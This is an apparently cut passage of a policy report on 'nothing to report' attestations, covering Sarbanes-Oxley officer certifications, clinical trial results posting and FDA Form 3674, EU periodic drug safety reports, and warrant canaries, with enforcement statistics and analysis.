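The best-known attempt to enforce the criminal penalty failed. HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, was accused of inventing at least $1.4 billion of profits. In March 2003 two of its former executives, William Owens and Weston Smith, pleaded guilty to offences that included false certification. Later that year a grand jury indicted Richard Scrushy, the founder and former chief executive.

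The jury acquitted Scrushy on every count in 2005. The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* reported that false certification was one of about three dozen charges, and that jurors had a 37-page verdict form to complete. Lawyers told the paper that the verdict was not really a judgement on the certification law. To convict Scrushy of false certification, the jury had to find that he knew the accounts were false. If it had, it would probably have convicted him of the underlying fraud too, which also required that knowledge. A signature makes it easier to identify who vouched for the accounts, but prosecutors still have to prove what the signer knew.

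No official count of section 906 prosecutions seems to exist, and unofficial accounts are incomplete. Madigan's *SOX*, published four years after the Act, counted "just a handful" of court cases for violations of any part of it. *Threat of Jail Time Has Not Yet Been Used* (2012), a law firm's blog post that drew on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, said the criminal penalty had not been used in ten years. The HealthSouth pleas show that this was an exaggeration, and at least one later indictment included false certification charges. The post also quotes David Cardona, a former FBI official, who thought financial cases "better left to regulators". He said the acquittal of two hedge fund managers in 2009 had made the government doubt it could persuade juries in complex cases.

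Regulators have not used the certification rule much either. Steinberg (2025), in *Unflexed Muscle*, reports that from 2020 to 2024 the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions accusing chief executives or finance chiefs of breaking it. In the abstract of the underlying article, Steinberg describes the charge as an add-on to other claims and calls enforcement against officers of the largest American companies, those in the S&P 500, "nearly nonexistent".

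About 6,000 companies file reports on domestic forms. With two officers each signing four reports a year, they produce roughly 240,000 signatures over five years, or fewer than one enforcement action for every 10,000 signatures. Most of the signatures were presumably truthful, so this is not the chance of being punished for a false one. But an officer considering a false nothing-to-report certification would have few recent examples to fear.

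### Whether company accounts improved

In the summer of 2002, shortly before the Act passed, the SEC ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts. One test of whether these oaths gave investors new information is whether a company's share price rose when it certified. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues found no such rise across the companies they studied. Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied only bank holding companies and found that their shares did rise.

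These findings are compatible. Investors may already have known which companies could certify, in which case the signatures would not have surprised them. Outsiders find a bank's loans particularly hard to value, so they might learn more from a bank's oath than from, say, a retailer's. Neither result shows whether signing made anyone more honest, since share prices reflect what investors believed.

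Coates argues that the Act improved reporting. Restatements rose at first, as auditors looked harder, and later fell as controls improved. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices for shares widened during the scandals and narrowed after the Act, which is consistent with greater trust in company accounts. In a 2013 GAO survey, 80% of companies said auditor attestation had benefited their controls and 53% said it had benefited their financial reporting, but only a quarter of the companies GAO approached gave usable replies. In a 2005 survey, 83% of finance chiefs at large companies agreed the Act had increased investor confidence, but only 33% agreed it had reduced fraud.

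The national trends could also reflect other changes. The Act set up a regulator to inspect audit firms, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), and strengthened boards' audit committees. Researchers cannot easily separate the effects of these reforms from those of the officers' signatures. Comparing companies helps a little. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) found that between 2005 and 2011, exempt companies generally restated more often than companies that needed an auditor's opinion. By 2014–2016 the difference had almost disappeared for established companies near the threshold, with 2.5% of exempt companies and 2.7% of non-exempt ones making a material restatement in an average year. The rate was 1.5% for the largest companies and 4.0% for newly listed exempt ones, but size and age alone could explain both figures.

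Cunningham reads the same history less favourably. Restatements peaked at 1,788 in 2006 and then fell sharply, but they rose by 10% in 2024, to 479. Cunningham argues that companies now design controls so that auditors can document them, and that audit teams have less time for the difficult accounting judgements that cause many restatements. Cunningham still thinks the officers' certifications work better than the auditors' reports, because officers are usually the ones who commit the fraud, and recommends that regulators give the certifications more weight.

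The cost is easier to establish. Early compliance cost large companies an average of $7.3 million and small ones $1.5 million, according to Cunningham, and recent annual budgets average $1.6 million and 11,800 hours of work. GAO found that a company's audit fee rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year it lost its exemption, though the sample was too small to generalise from. Coates answers that audit fees have barely changed since 2012 after inflation. Cunningham also partly blames the Act for the fall in the number of public companies from about 6,500 to 4,000, but Coates notes that a record number of companies went public in 2021, when the Act had been in force for 19 years.

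### What happened as signing became routine

The paperwork hypothesis predicts that an attestation weakens with repetition, and the first few years under section 404 fit this fairly well. Rice and Weber found that a shrinking share of companies with weaknesses reported them. Auditors' adverse opinions on controls fell from 480 in 2005 to a low of 139. Weber has pointed out that regulators could not tell whether such a decline meant better controls or less reporting.

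Regulators became concerned that companies had paid less attention to their controls between 2005 and 2009, and in 2010 began pressing auditors to test them more thoroughly. McCallen and colleagues found that the extra cost of complying with section 404(b) had shrunk in 2009 and 2010 but returned to roughly its early level from 2011. The number of adverse opinions also rose again, to 246. The wording of the officers' statements had hardly changed, so the extra work more likely came from renewed inspection than from the signature.

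More work did not necessarily produce better reports. McCallen and colleagues found no improvement in accounts over a period that includes these years. An audit committee member told GAO that auditors at one company spent 8,000 hours testing controls in 2024, up from 3,000 in 2012. PCAOB officials replied that their standard had not changed since 2007. Inspectors can apparently stop signers and auditors from neglecting a form, but they can also lead them to spend much of the additional time on documents.

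### The proposal to drop auditors for most companies

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt many more companies from section 404(b). Under its *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a company would generally need an auditor's opinion on its controls only if it had at least $2 billion of publicly held shares for two years running and had been filing reports for at least five years.

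The SEC estimates that 26.7% of companies would become exempt, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. That is roughly 1,600 companies. The proposal would bring the exempt share to about 81% of companies, but these account for only 6.5% of the value of publicly held shares, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*. Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings* notes that management at every company would still have to assess its own controls. Exempt companies would therefore still file the null report, but without an independent check on it.

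If Ge and colleagues' estimates applied to the newly exempt companies, the share of "effective" reports that were false would rise from 5.8% to 9.3%. The real change could be smaller or larger, since these companies are bigger than those in the study. Readers could at least tell which reports an auditor had checked, because the annual report form has had a box for this since 2020. GAO recommended something similar in 2013.

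Accounting firms have an interest in keeping the current rule because more than $400 million in fees is at risk, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026). Georgiev (2026), a law professor who supports simpler categories, objected in a letter to the SEC that Congress had meant the relief for new companies to be temporary. The proposal would make it permanent for any company that stayed below the threshold, and Georgiev doubts that the SEC has the legal authority to make that change. At the end of October 2026, the proposal was still pending and critics in Congress were urging the SEC to withdraw it.

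## Posting clinical trial results

Investors usually don't learn that a company wrongly called its controls effective until something goes wrong, such as a restatement. In medical research, outsiders can notice a missing report the day after its deadline, because American law requires many trials to be listed on ClinicalTrials.gov, the National Library of Medicine's public online register, long before they have results. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that the register held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024.

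### From registration to results

The duty to post results comes from the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. The Final Rule, a regulation in force since 2017, settled which trials the duty covers. Early safety trials of drugs (phase 1), small feasibility studies of devices and observational research are exempt, so the law does not require results for most entries in the register.

*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains that the sponsor of a covered trial, the organisation or person that starts and controls it, must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. The entry names the trial's main outcome and the date the sponsor expects to finish measuring it. The sponsor must post a summary of the results within 12 months of the last participant's final visit for that outcome.

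The deadline for posting trial results does not depend on what the trial found, so a sponsor must post a failure as promptly as a success. A drug company's bad news is often a null result, in which patients did no better on the drug than without it, and the rules make the company disclose it even if it would rather not. AI developers hope to publish null results such as "we found no dangerous capability", so a rule for them would have to guard against those results rather than force their disclosure.

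Sponsors can delay posting results if they certify that regulators have not yet approved the product, or have not approved the use being tested. In a letter to the drug company Duchesnay, FDA also mentioned waivers and extensions for good cause. A sponsor has to file something to get any of these, which distinguishes a trial with permission to wait from one that is simply late.

### Form FDA 3674

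The 2007 Act also created a nothing-to-report attestation in the strict sense. Since December 2007, anyone who applies to FDA to test a new drug in people, or to sell a drug or device, has generally had to attach "a certification that all applicable requirements of this subsection have been met". Applicants do this on Form FDA 3674. Instructions from FDA (2017) describe three boxes:

- Box A states that the application does not refer to any clinical trial data.
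- Box B states that it refers to trials, but that the register's rules do not yet apply to any of them.
- Box C states that the rules apply to at least one of the trials and that the applicant has met them.

An applicant who ticks Box C must also list the trials' registration numbers, if the register has issued them. According to guidance from FDA (2017), these numbers help the agency link its decisions to particular trials. When FDA acts on an application, it notifies the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the research agency that includes the National Library of Medicine, so NIH knows that results will fall due. It is illegal to leave out the form or to knowingly sign a false certification.

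The form has a narrow scope. Applicants certify only what is true on the day they sign, and an applicant who wants permission to begin a trial has no results to post yet. The form also covers only trials that the application mentions and for which the applicant is responsible, so a company that abandons one drug after a failed trial and then applies to sell another would not normally have to certify anything about the failed trial.

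FDA has accepted part of the paperwork hypothesis. It decided not to insist on the form for four kinds of submission, including most minor changes to approved products, because companies would often have already certified the same trials. FDA concluded that asking them again would be "repetitive and would serve little or no purpose".

There seems to be no published count of false certifications. The closest evidence is in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018), which examined trials behind the approval of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Sponsors had posted results for only 10 of the 101 trials that predated the Act's requirements, but for all 41 of the trials subject to them. An applicant would have to list those 41 trials on the form. However, 32 of the 41 sets of results appeared within 30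 days of the drug's approval, which suggests that approval prompted the posting. Companies also have good reason to avoid displeasing an agency that is reviewing their product, so the signature may have added little.

### Counting the missing reports

The trial register publishes the date on which the data should be complete. This removes much of the uncertainty that, in Dye's model, lets managers conceal bad news by staying silent.

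In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) showed that outsiders can use a public list of trials to count missing results. They downloaded all 316,342 entries in September 2019 and wrote software to apply the legal criteria. They removed 294,817 trials that the law did not cover, 16,650 that were not yet due and 666 with permission to delay. That left 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 of these (40.9%) and on time or late for 2,686 (63.8%), leaving 1,523 with no results. Nobody can make a comparable count for company controls, because nobody has a list of the companies whose controls are weak.

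The list alone was not enough, because for ten years after the Act passed, lawyers and researchers disagreed about which trials the Act covered. Earlier studies of compliance wrongly included exempt trials. The Final Rule tied the criteria to particular fields in the register, so a computer program could apply them. Some doubt remains, partly because the register withholds a few commercially confidential details. In 2026 FDA estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered had no results, while an independent tracker put the missing share at 21.5%, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026). TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial results to be public, blames a badly written law that makes FDA search each trial's files to see whether the trial is covered.

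The absence of a published paper can also be evidence of a disappointing result. Among the older trials that Zou and colleagues examined, all 72 with positive results were published in a journal. Of the 29 without positive results, 10 went unpublished and another 7 were published with a misleading interpretation. A reader who knew only that one of these 101 trials existed would have put the chance of a disappointing result at 29%, but should have raised it to 100% after searching for a paper and finding none. Milgrom expected buyers to be suspicious in this way, but readers can apply that suspicion only to trials they know about. The sample is small and includes only drugs that FDA eventually approved, so the inference will seldom be this certain.

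Failing to post a trial's results does not prove an intent to deceive. TranspariMED considers deliberate concealment less common at universities, where academics have little career incentive to write up a treatment that failed. The results are missing either way, but when nobody meant to hide them, a deadline and someone to do the paperwork would do more to get them posted than fear of punishment for lying.

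Sponsors enter their own dates in the register, a weakness that matters for any similar scheme. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites work by Jones and colleagues showing that some researchers left completed trials marked "ongoing" indefinitely to avoid disclosing results. Sponsors are legally responsible for the accuracy of their entries, but software that reads the register cannot flag missing results for a trial still marked "ongoing".

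### Which sponsors report

DeVito and colleagues found that in 2019, after allowing for the size and type of trial, a company's odds of reporting on time were about three times those of a university or other non-government sponsor. The gap between experienced and inexperienced sponsors was even larger. Those with the most registered trials had 17 times the odds of ever reporting compared with those that had the fewest. The United States government did worst, reporting only 31.4% of its own trials on time.

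This pattern seems to reflect differences in organisation more than in honesty. A large drug company employs people to meet regulatory deadlines, while a hospital doctor may run one trial and move on. In a survey published in 2018, only 35% of American academic organisations had a policy on reporting results, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. Public funding does not seem to have solved the problem. *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols* reports that about half of the trials NIH funded between 2019 and 2022 had results posted on time.

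However, company trials that missed the deadline were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported, even though companies' reports clustered around the deadline. The companies may not want anyone to read some of those results.

### Letters without fines

The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day that a trial's results are overdue. DeVito and colleagues calculated that strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion by September 2019. At that point, they could find no fines and no public record of enforcement under the Final Rule.

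FDA now begins with a letter called a pre-notice, which invites the sponsor to correct a possible violation. If that fails, the agency can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, and a sponsor who does not correct the violation within 30 days may face a fine. As of mid-2026, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listed eight formal notices since 2021 and no fines. Five notices went to companies, two to individual doctors and one to a foundation, but none to a university or one of the biggest drug companies. In response to a petition from Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, FDA agreed to publish its pre-notices but declined to impose fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

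In March 2026 FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results or had not completed the register's quality checks. FDA (2026) described the messages as a request for voluntary compliance before it considered further action. The agency later said that automated email made the most of its resources, since formal cases require staff to review each trial. Christopher Morten, a law professor behind the petition, worried that the exercise might be "more symbolic than substantive", and Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania said FDA should simply impose fines. In October FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

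Supporters of reminders can point to six European countries where medicines regulators began prompting late sponsors. TranspariMED called the results "remarkably successful", according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*. TranspariMED had urged FDA to try the same approach, so it is not a neutral judge. It plans to request the list of sponsors that FDA contacted and name those that still have not reported. That should better test whether reminders work without fines.

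Public trackers apply a different sort of pressure. *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* describes a site that the Bennett Institute at Oxford built to increase accountability and help researchers report their trials. DeVito and colleagues designed it to list every overdue trial by sponsor and to update daily. Its effect is hard to measure. The share of trials reported on time hardly changed between July 2018 and September 2019. By 2026 the share of due trials missing results had fallen from 36.2% in DeVito and colleagues' count to 21.5% in the independent tracker's, but part of that fall would have happened anyway. As the pool of due trials gets older, slow sponsors have more time to post, so the proportion with results can rise even if no sponsor becomes more punctual.

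### Late reports and hollow ones

The European Union's newer register, the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS), covers drug trials under a law that took effect in 2022. Sponsors must normally post results within a year of a trial's end, and national regulators enforce the rule. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* reports that, of the first 234 trials due to post results, 116 had results on time, 20 were late and 98 had no substantive results.

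The European Medicines Agency (EMA) answered complaints from health groups with its *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), which announced steps to improve reporting. The EMA now publishes the share of due trials that lack results, which it puts below 10%, and the system sends sponsors automatic reminders. Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, praises the agency for publishing this share, because a count of posted results would not have shown how many were missing.

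| Trials counted | Results on time | Results at any time |
|---|---|---|
| US, September 2019 (DeVito and colleagues) | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| US, 2026 (FDA estimate) | – | 70.4% |
| US, 2026 (independent tracker) | – | 78.5% |
| EU, first 234 trials due on CTIS | 49.6% | 58.1% |
| EU, 2026 (EMA) | – | over 90% |

The figures in the last two rows of the table are far apart. Some sponsors will have caught up since the first study, and outsiders cannot see every deadline extension. The two counts may also differ in how they treat empty documents. Citeline's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists the faults that the researchers found in uploaded summaries. Some gave no number of participants or no data for the main outcome, some said that analysis was still under way, and others had the data blacked out. Bruckner notes that regulators do not appear to check whether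 a document contains what the law requires. If a regulator measures only whether a file has arrived, a sponsor can meet the target with a file that lacks the required information.

The American register is stricter, since its staff review the quality of each submission. DeVito and colleagues cite earlier research which found the register's entries generally good and often more complete than the journal article on the same trial. Yet *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* found that, for the first main outcome, only half of completed trials with posted results gave an estimate of the treatment's effect or a p-value, which measures how surprising the data would be if the treatment did nothing. Of those that did, 60% had statistically significant results. The share with significant results seemed much lower among the rest, so the missing numbers may conceal disappointing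 results in much the same way as missing reports.

A complete report can still mislead if the sponsor changes what counts as the main outcome after seeing the data. Suppose a useless drug has no effect on any of ten independent outcomes, and the usual threshold lets each one appear significant by chance 5% of the time. The probability that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A sponsor free to choose the main outcome after the trial could therefore present the drug as a success in two trials out of five. Registration limits this by recording the main outcome in advance. The register also keeps old versions of each entry so readers can see what changed.

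Someone still has to check the posted results against the published article. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared the two for large late-stage trials in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of cases. That figure covers discrepancies of any kind, so it does not show how often a sponsor switched outcomes or reached a different conclusion. But the mismatches reached print even though these were prominent trials that had passed through journal review.

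## Periodic safety reports on medicines

A company that sells a medicine in the European Union may have to report on its safety for decades. It does this through periodic safety update reports, which review what the company has learned about the medicine's risks and benefits. Each report is due on a fixed date, even if the company has learned nothing new. In 2012 the EU excused most makers of generic medicines from this duty, which lets us examine what regulators lose when they stop collecting routine reports that contain nothing new.

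### What a company has to file

Trials before approval involve a limited number of closely monitored patients and often exclude people with other illnesses. Rare harms such as severe liver injury may therefore appear only once a medicine is on sale. EMA's *ICH guideline E2C (R2) on periodic benefit-risk evaluation report (PBRER)* (2013) sets out a common format for periodic reports on medicines on sale. Drug regulators and the industry agree technical standards like this one through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH).

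Under EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VII* (2013), a company normally files one report for each active substance it sells. It has 70 days after the data cut-off date to file, or 90 if the report covers more than a year. By default, it reports every six months until the product has been on the market for two years, then once a year for two years, then every three years.

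The report has 20 numbered sections. In one, the company estimates how many patients have taken its medicine and explains how it made the estimate. Another lists signals, meaning evidence for a new side effect, or a new aspect of a known one, that is strong enough to justify further checks. Towards the end, the company has to judge whether the benefits still outweigh the risks for each approved use.

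The ICH guideline requires a company to complete every section of the report, and "when no information is available, this should be stated". If a regulator has asked the company to monitor a particular topic, the company must report the result even if it is negative. Where nothing has changed, the company may reuse text from its previous report if it reviews the text first.

The title page carries a signature, and the European appendix contains something close to a nothing-to-report attestation. According to EMA's *Explanatory Note to GVP Module VII* (2026), the company must confirm there that it has considered whether its findings affect the label (the official product information for doctors and patients). If the company concludes that the label needs no change but the assessor finds relevant data in the report, the assessor can ask for more.

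### How regulators assess the reports

EMA publishes a legally binding list that gives each active substance a cut-off date and a reporting frequency. Companies that sell the same substance in different EU countries therefore report on the same period, and regulators assess their reports together. Assessors generally send questions on day 60 of the assessment, and companies have 30 days to answer. EMA's safety committee then recommends leaving the licences unchanged, changing the label, or restricting, suspending or revoking a licence. A new warning normally applies to every product in the assessment, including those whose makers saw no problem.

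Reading companies' safety reports together makes it easier to spot when "nothing to report" is wrong. If ten companies each learned of one case of a rare reaction, each might reasonably dismiss it, but an assessor with all ten cases would see a cluster. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* similarly argues that combined data can reveal that a side effect depends on the dose or is becoming more common.

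In *The role of Periodic Safety Update Reports in the safety management*, Ebbers, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues (2012) counted the outcomes of assessments from shortly before the reform. They read 70 reports on biological medicines, such as antibodies and hormones, that companies had filed between July 2008 and June 2010. An assessment could have more than one of the outcomes in the table.

| Outcome of the assessment | Reports | Share |
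|---|---|---|
| Continued monitoring of a known concern | 55 | 79% |
| Missing data, poor presentation or other quality problems to correct | 46 | 66% |
| Change to the label | 26 | 37% |
| New potential safety concern | 23 | 33% |
| No follow-up of any kind | 5 | 7% |
| Change in the overall balance of benefit and risk | 0 | 0% |

Almost two-thirds of the assessments led to no change to the label, but only 7% ended with no further action required. The last row excludes two products that regulators had already suspended. In two out of three cases the assessor found something to correct in the report itself, which shows that regulators read the reports.

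Ebbers and colleagues could compare two consecutive reports for 45 products. The first reports had raised 106 new potential concerns. By the next report, just over half of these (55) had led only to another request, 31 needed no further action, and seven had led to a label change. The study followed each concern for only one more report, so some label changes may have come later.

Newer figures should be easier to collect. Wired-Gov's *Simpler way to access outcomes for nationally authorised medicines* describes an EMA search page that lets anyone filter the joint assessments of these medicines by regulatory outcome.

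### Whether periodic reports find risks earlier

Both guidelines direct companies to report urgent news through faster channels rather than save it for the next periodic report. They describe the periodic report as a review of accumulated evidence, though one that may occasionally turn up a new risk. This is sensible given the schedule. On a three-year cycle, a risk that emerged at a random moment would wait an average of 18 months for the next cut-off date, and then up to 90 days for the report.

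Even so, periodic reports seem to contribute to many discoveries. Alvarez and colleagues (2010), cited by Ebbers and colleagues, found that 64% of a selection of side effects were first detected through these reports. An earlier study by Ebbers's team found that the reports contributed to roughly 40% of regulatory actions on a sample of biological medicines.

Spanish evidence favours individual case reports. *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* covers almost 100 alerts over seven years. The alerts were most often based on spontaneous reports, in which doctors, patients and others describe suspected side effects unprompted. About one alert in ten ended with the drug being withdrawn from the market.

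These results conflict less than they seem to, because periodic reports compile the same spontaneous reports. When someone first notices a pattern of cases in a periodic report, one study may credit the report and another the cases. Alerts also tend to concern urgent risks, which companies are supposed to report without waiting for the next periodic report.

None of this shows how many risks regulators would have missed without periodic reports. As Ebbers and colleagues point out, every product had to have them, so there was no comparison group.

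### What happened when generics stopped reporting

The 2012 reform exempted generic medicines from routine periodic safety reports, along with homeopathic products, traditional herbal products and medicines approved on the basis of long-established use. Regulators can still require reports from these products' makers. They can make reporting a condition of a product's licence, or demand a report if safety data worry them or if nobody is reporting on the substance, for instance because the original brand has left the market. The list of substances shows where they have done so. EMA still expects exempt companies to monitor their products and report anything that changes the balance of benefit and risk.

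The reform also replaced the fixed schedule with intervals based on risk. Of the 3,349 entries on the first list, 1,880 received a 13-year interval (Gordillo-Marañón, Candore and colleagues, 2024, *Predicting the submission frequency of periodic safety update reports*). Most of these were old products without pressing safety problems.

There seems to be no published estimate of the money saved by exempting generics, but the longer intervals clearly saved a lot of work. On the old three-year cycle, those 1,880 entries would have needed about 630 assessments a year. Regulators expected about 870 other assessments a year between 2022 and 2032, so keeping the old cycle would have increased the workload by roughly 70%. This calculation ignores changes to the list since 2012. It also leaves out the saving from exempting generics, which might cut the reports per cycle from 21 to one for a substance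 with one original brand and 20 generic versions.

It is harder to establish whether anyone missed a risk. A good test would compare how quickly new warnings reached the labels of substances with and without routine reports, but no such study seems to exist. Ebbers and colleagues provide indirect evidence. Among products more than ten years old, 3 of 20 reports (15%) led to a label change, compared with 23 of 50 (46%) for newer products. They took this as support for less frequent reporting on established products. But reports on older products still led to some label changes, and with so few reports the true share could plausibly lie between 3% and 38%. The sample also consisted of biological medicines, so the results may differ for ordinary generic tablets.

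The exemption probably leaves two gaps in reporting. Once generics have taken most of the market, the original maker's report may cover only a small share of patients. Gordillo-Marañón and colleagues found exposure estimates for only a limited set of substances, and few of those estimates covered generics. A fault in one company's version, such as an impurity, would not appear in another company's report. Spontaneous reports could still reveal both types of problem.

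By 2022, there were still 1,188 entries due for their first review in 2025, too many for the assessors to handle, so Gordillo-Marañón and colleagues built a statistical model to suggest new intervals. They asked national regulators to propose intervals for 45 substances, then fitted the model to the answers using information such as the substance's age and how many recent signals had required action. The model accounted for up to 70% of the variation. It suggested an interval of nine to ten years for about three-quarters of the postponed substances they analysed.

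The model reproduces experts' judgement about how often to ask for reports. It was not fitted to data on how often past reports had uncovered a risk, so it cannot show that long intervals are safe. Staffing also affected the timetable. If assessments had stayed at 868 a year, some substances would still have been waiting for one in 2100. EMA's safety committee endorsed the new intervals, and regulators chose a plan for about 1,000 assessments a year, which should reach every substance by 2038. Gordillo-Marañón and colleagues expect a minimal effect on patients because other safety monitoring continues. Most of them worked at EMA, so their forecast is largely the regulator's view of its own reform.

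If the old reports on generics were mere paperwork, ending them should have done patients little harm, and nothing published so far contradicts that. But regulators no longer receive even a report showing that somebody at an exempt company reviewed the data, and they can't spot a missed report when none is due.

### What makes "no new signal" checkable

"We found no new signal" means little unless the reader knows how many people took the medicine. Suppose a reaction affects a proportion *p* of patients, and a company has seen no cases among *n* patients. The largest *p* that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no cases satisfies

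(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Zero cases among 3,000 patients therefore suggests a risk below about 1 in 1,000, and zero among 300,000 suggests one below about 1 in 100,000. This assumes the company hears of every case. If it hears of only a proportion *r* of the cases among *n* patients, the limit rises to 3/(*rn*). With 300,000 patients and one case in ten reported, the company can rule out only risks above about 1 in 10,000.

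Under the ICH guideline, a company should give the number of patients exposed to the drug where possible, along with the method behind the estimate and its limitations. It may use sales figures, such as tonnes of the drug, only if it has nothing better. It should calculate exposure the same way each time. If it changes method, it must show both calculations, so that it cannot make a side effect look rarer by switching to a higher patient count without disclosing the change. EMA also expects an explanation if the totals in successive reports do not match.

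For each signal it has finished evaluating, the company should also give its data sources and search criteria, including the medical terms it looked up. The terms matter because a search for one name of a condition can miss cases that doctors recorded under another. EMA gives juvenile idiopathic arthritis and Still's disease as one example.

However, the report need not include the company's routine methods for spotting signals, because the company describes them in a separate file on its safety system. A report that lists no signals can therefore contain very little about how the company looked for them. The regulator would have to consult the other file to tell a thorough search from a careless one.

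The strongest check is that regulators hold much of the evidence themselves. Assessors can compare a company's claims with the case reports in EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects. Companies have had access to the database since 2017 and now have a legal duty to monitor it. A company that wrote "no new signal" when the database contained a cluster of liver failures would risk being contradicted immediately, and EMA warns that serious concerns about a report's quality can lead to an inspection. But the database cannot reveal a side effect that nobody has reported, so it is better for checking whether companies disclose known problems than whether they detect new ones.

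### The complaint about duplicated paperwork

The periodic reports in Ebbers and colleagues' sample had a median length of 396 pages, and the longest was 30,901 pages. Without the detailed listings of individual cases, the median was 69 pages.

Companies also had to prepare overlapping documents for medicines still in trials and for risk management plans. According to the EMA text of the ICH guideline, overlaps and inconsistencies between these documents made them inefficient to produce, and the 2012 revision was partly meant to reduce duplicated effort. Regulators introduced a modular format, which lets a company write a section once and use it in several documents. They also stopped routinely requiring case listings. Under the 2026 note, assessors should consider whether listings or a full review of past cases are likely to reveal anything useful before requesting them.

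Some of these simplifications make a null report harder to judge. Reused text can look the same whether or not anyone reviewed it, and a report without case listings depends more on the company's own summary. The regulator's database makes up for part of this loss. The rules also discourage vague wording. For example, EMA considers it insufficiently informative for a company to report an "interruption of the placing on the market" without explaining the safety reasons.

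Paperwork also grew because regulators rarely accepted a null result as final. Ebbers and colleagues found that assessments seldom concluded that a suspected risk was no longer a concern, so companies could keep reporting on it for years. Under the 2026 note, a company that has disproved a signal to the safety committee's satisfaction should not normally face further precautionary requests about it. It can also propose to stop monitoring a topic after a negative result. This gives companies a reason to document their searches well, but it also rewards them for finding nothing, so the assessor still has to check how thoroughly they searched.

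## Warrant canaries

A warrant canary is a company's published statement that it has received no secret government order. The company plans to stop publishing the statement if it receives one. For example, an email provider might state every three months that it has received no secret order to hand over its users' data. If it then receives an order it is forbidden to mention, it leaves the statement out of its next update, and attentive users can guess why. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground, which fell ill from carbon monoxide before the miners did.

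Companies publish canaries voluntarily, so a canary is a null report but not strictly an attestation. It is still the clearest example of a regular statement whose lapse conveys information.

### Secret orders and the first canaries

Most canaries concern American national security orders. With a national security letter, the FBI can demand records without a judge's approval. These can include the email addresses a user has contacted, but not the messages themselves. If a senior official certifies that disclosure could cause harm, the recipient must keep the letter's existence secret. Orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) can also cover the content of messages, and recipients generally have to keep the orders secret. The FBI issued more than 15,000 national security letters seeking information on Americans and US residents in 2012, according to *Warrant Canaries and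 Disclosure by Design* (Wexler, 2014).

Librarians were early users of the idea. In 2002 the librarian Jessamyn West published signs stating that the FBI had not been there, which a library could take down after a visit. A reader commenting on West's later post, *The FBI, and whether they've been here or not*, pointed out a flaw, and West did not disagree. The reader's library shared its catalogue and email with a county consortium, which outsourced both to other companies. The FBI could demand records from one of those companies without the library ever finding out. An honest librarian could therefore leave the sign up after the FBI had demanded the library's records.

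The cloud storage company rsync.net adopted the first commercial canary in 2006. The company promises a weekly message with a cryptographic signature to show that it wrote the message, and recent headlines to show that nobody prepared it long in advance. The message of 14 July 2025 included Reuters headlines and two baseball scores. But rsync.net acknowledges on its *Warrant Canary* page that neither precaution would stop someone from forcing it to sign a false statement. SpiderOak, another storage company, tried to make that harder in 2014 by requiring signatures from three people in different places.

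### Silence and lies

A gag order can require a company to stay silent, but renewing a canary that is no longer true would be lying. Supporters of canaries argue that the government cannot force a company to lie, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits compelled speech as well as censorship. *What is a warrant canary?*, a 2014 guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cites a ruling that New Hampshire could not make people display the state motto on their licence plates. Courts have sometimes allowed compulsory messages such as cigarette warnings, but they have tended to require the message to be true.

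Wexler sets out how a case over a forced false canary might go. Outside advertising and similar commercial speech, a government that compels even a true statement must pass strict scrutiny, which means showing that the rule is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. A forced lie should face at least as strict a test. The government might fail it because it already lets companies report national security orders in broad ranges such as 0–249, which is less drastic than making them lie. The government could reply that switching from "none" to "0–249" would itself reveal that an order had arrived. Wexler also thinks that if a court upheld the gag order under the strictest tests for censorship, a forced false canary would probably survive too.

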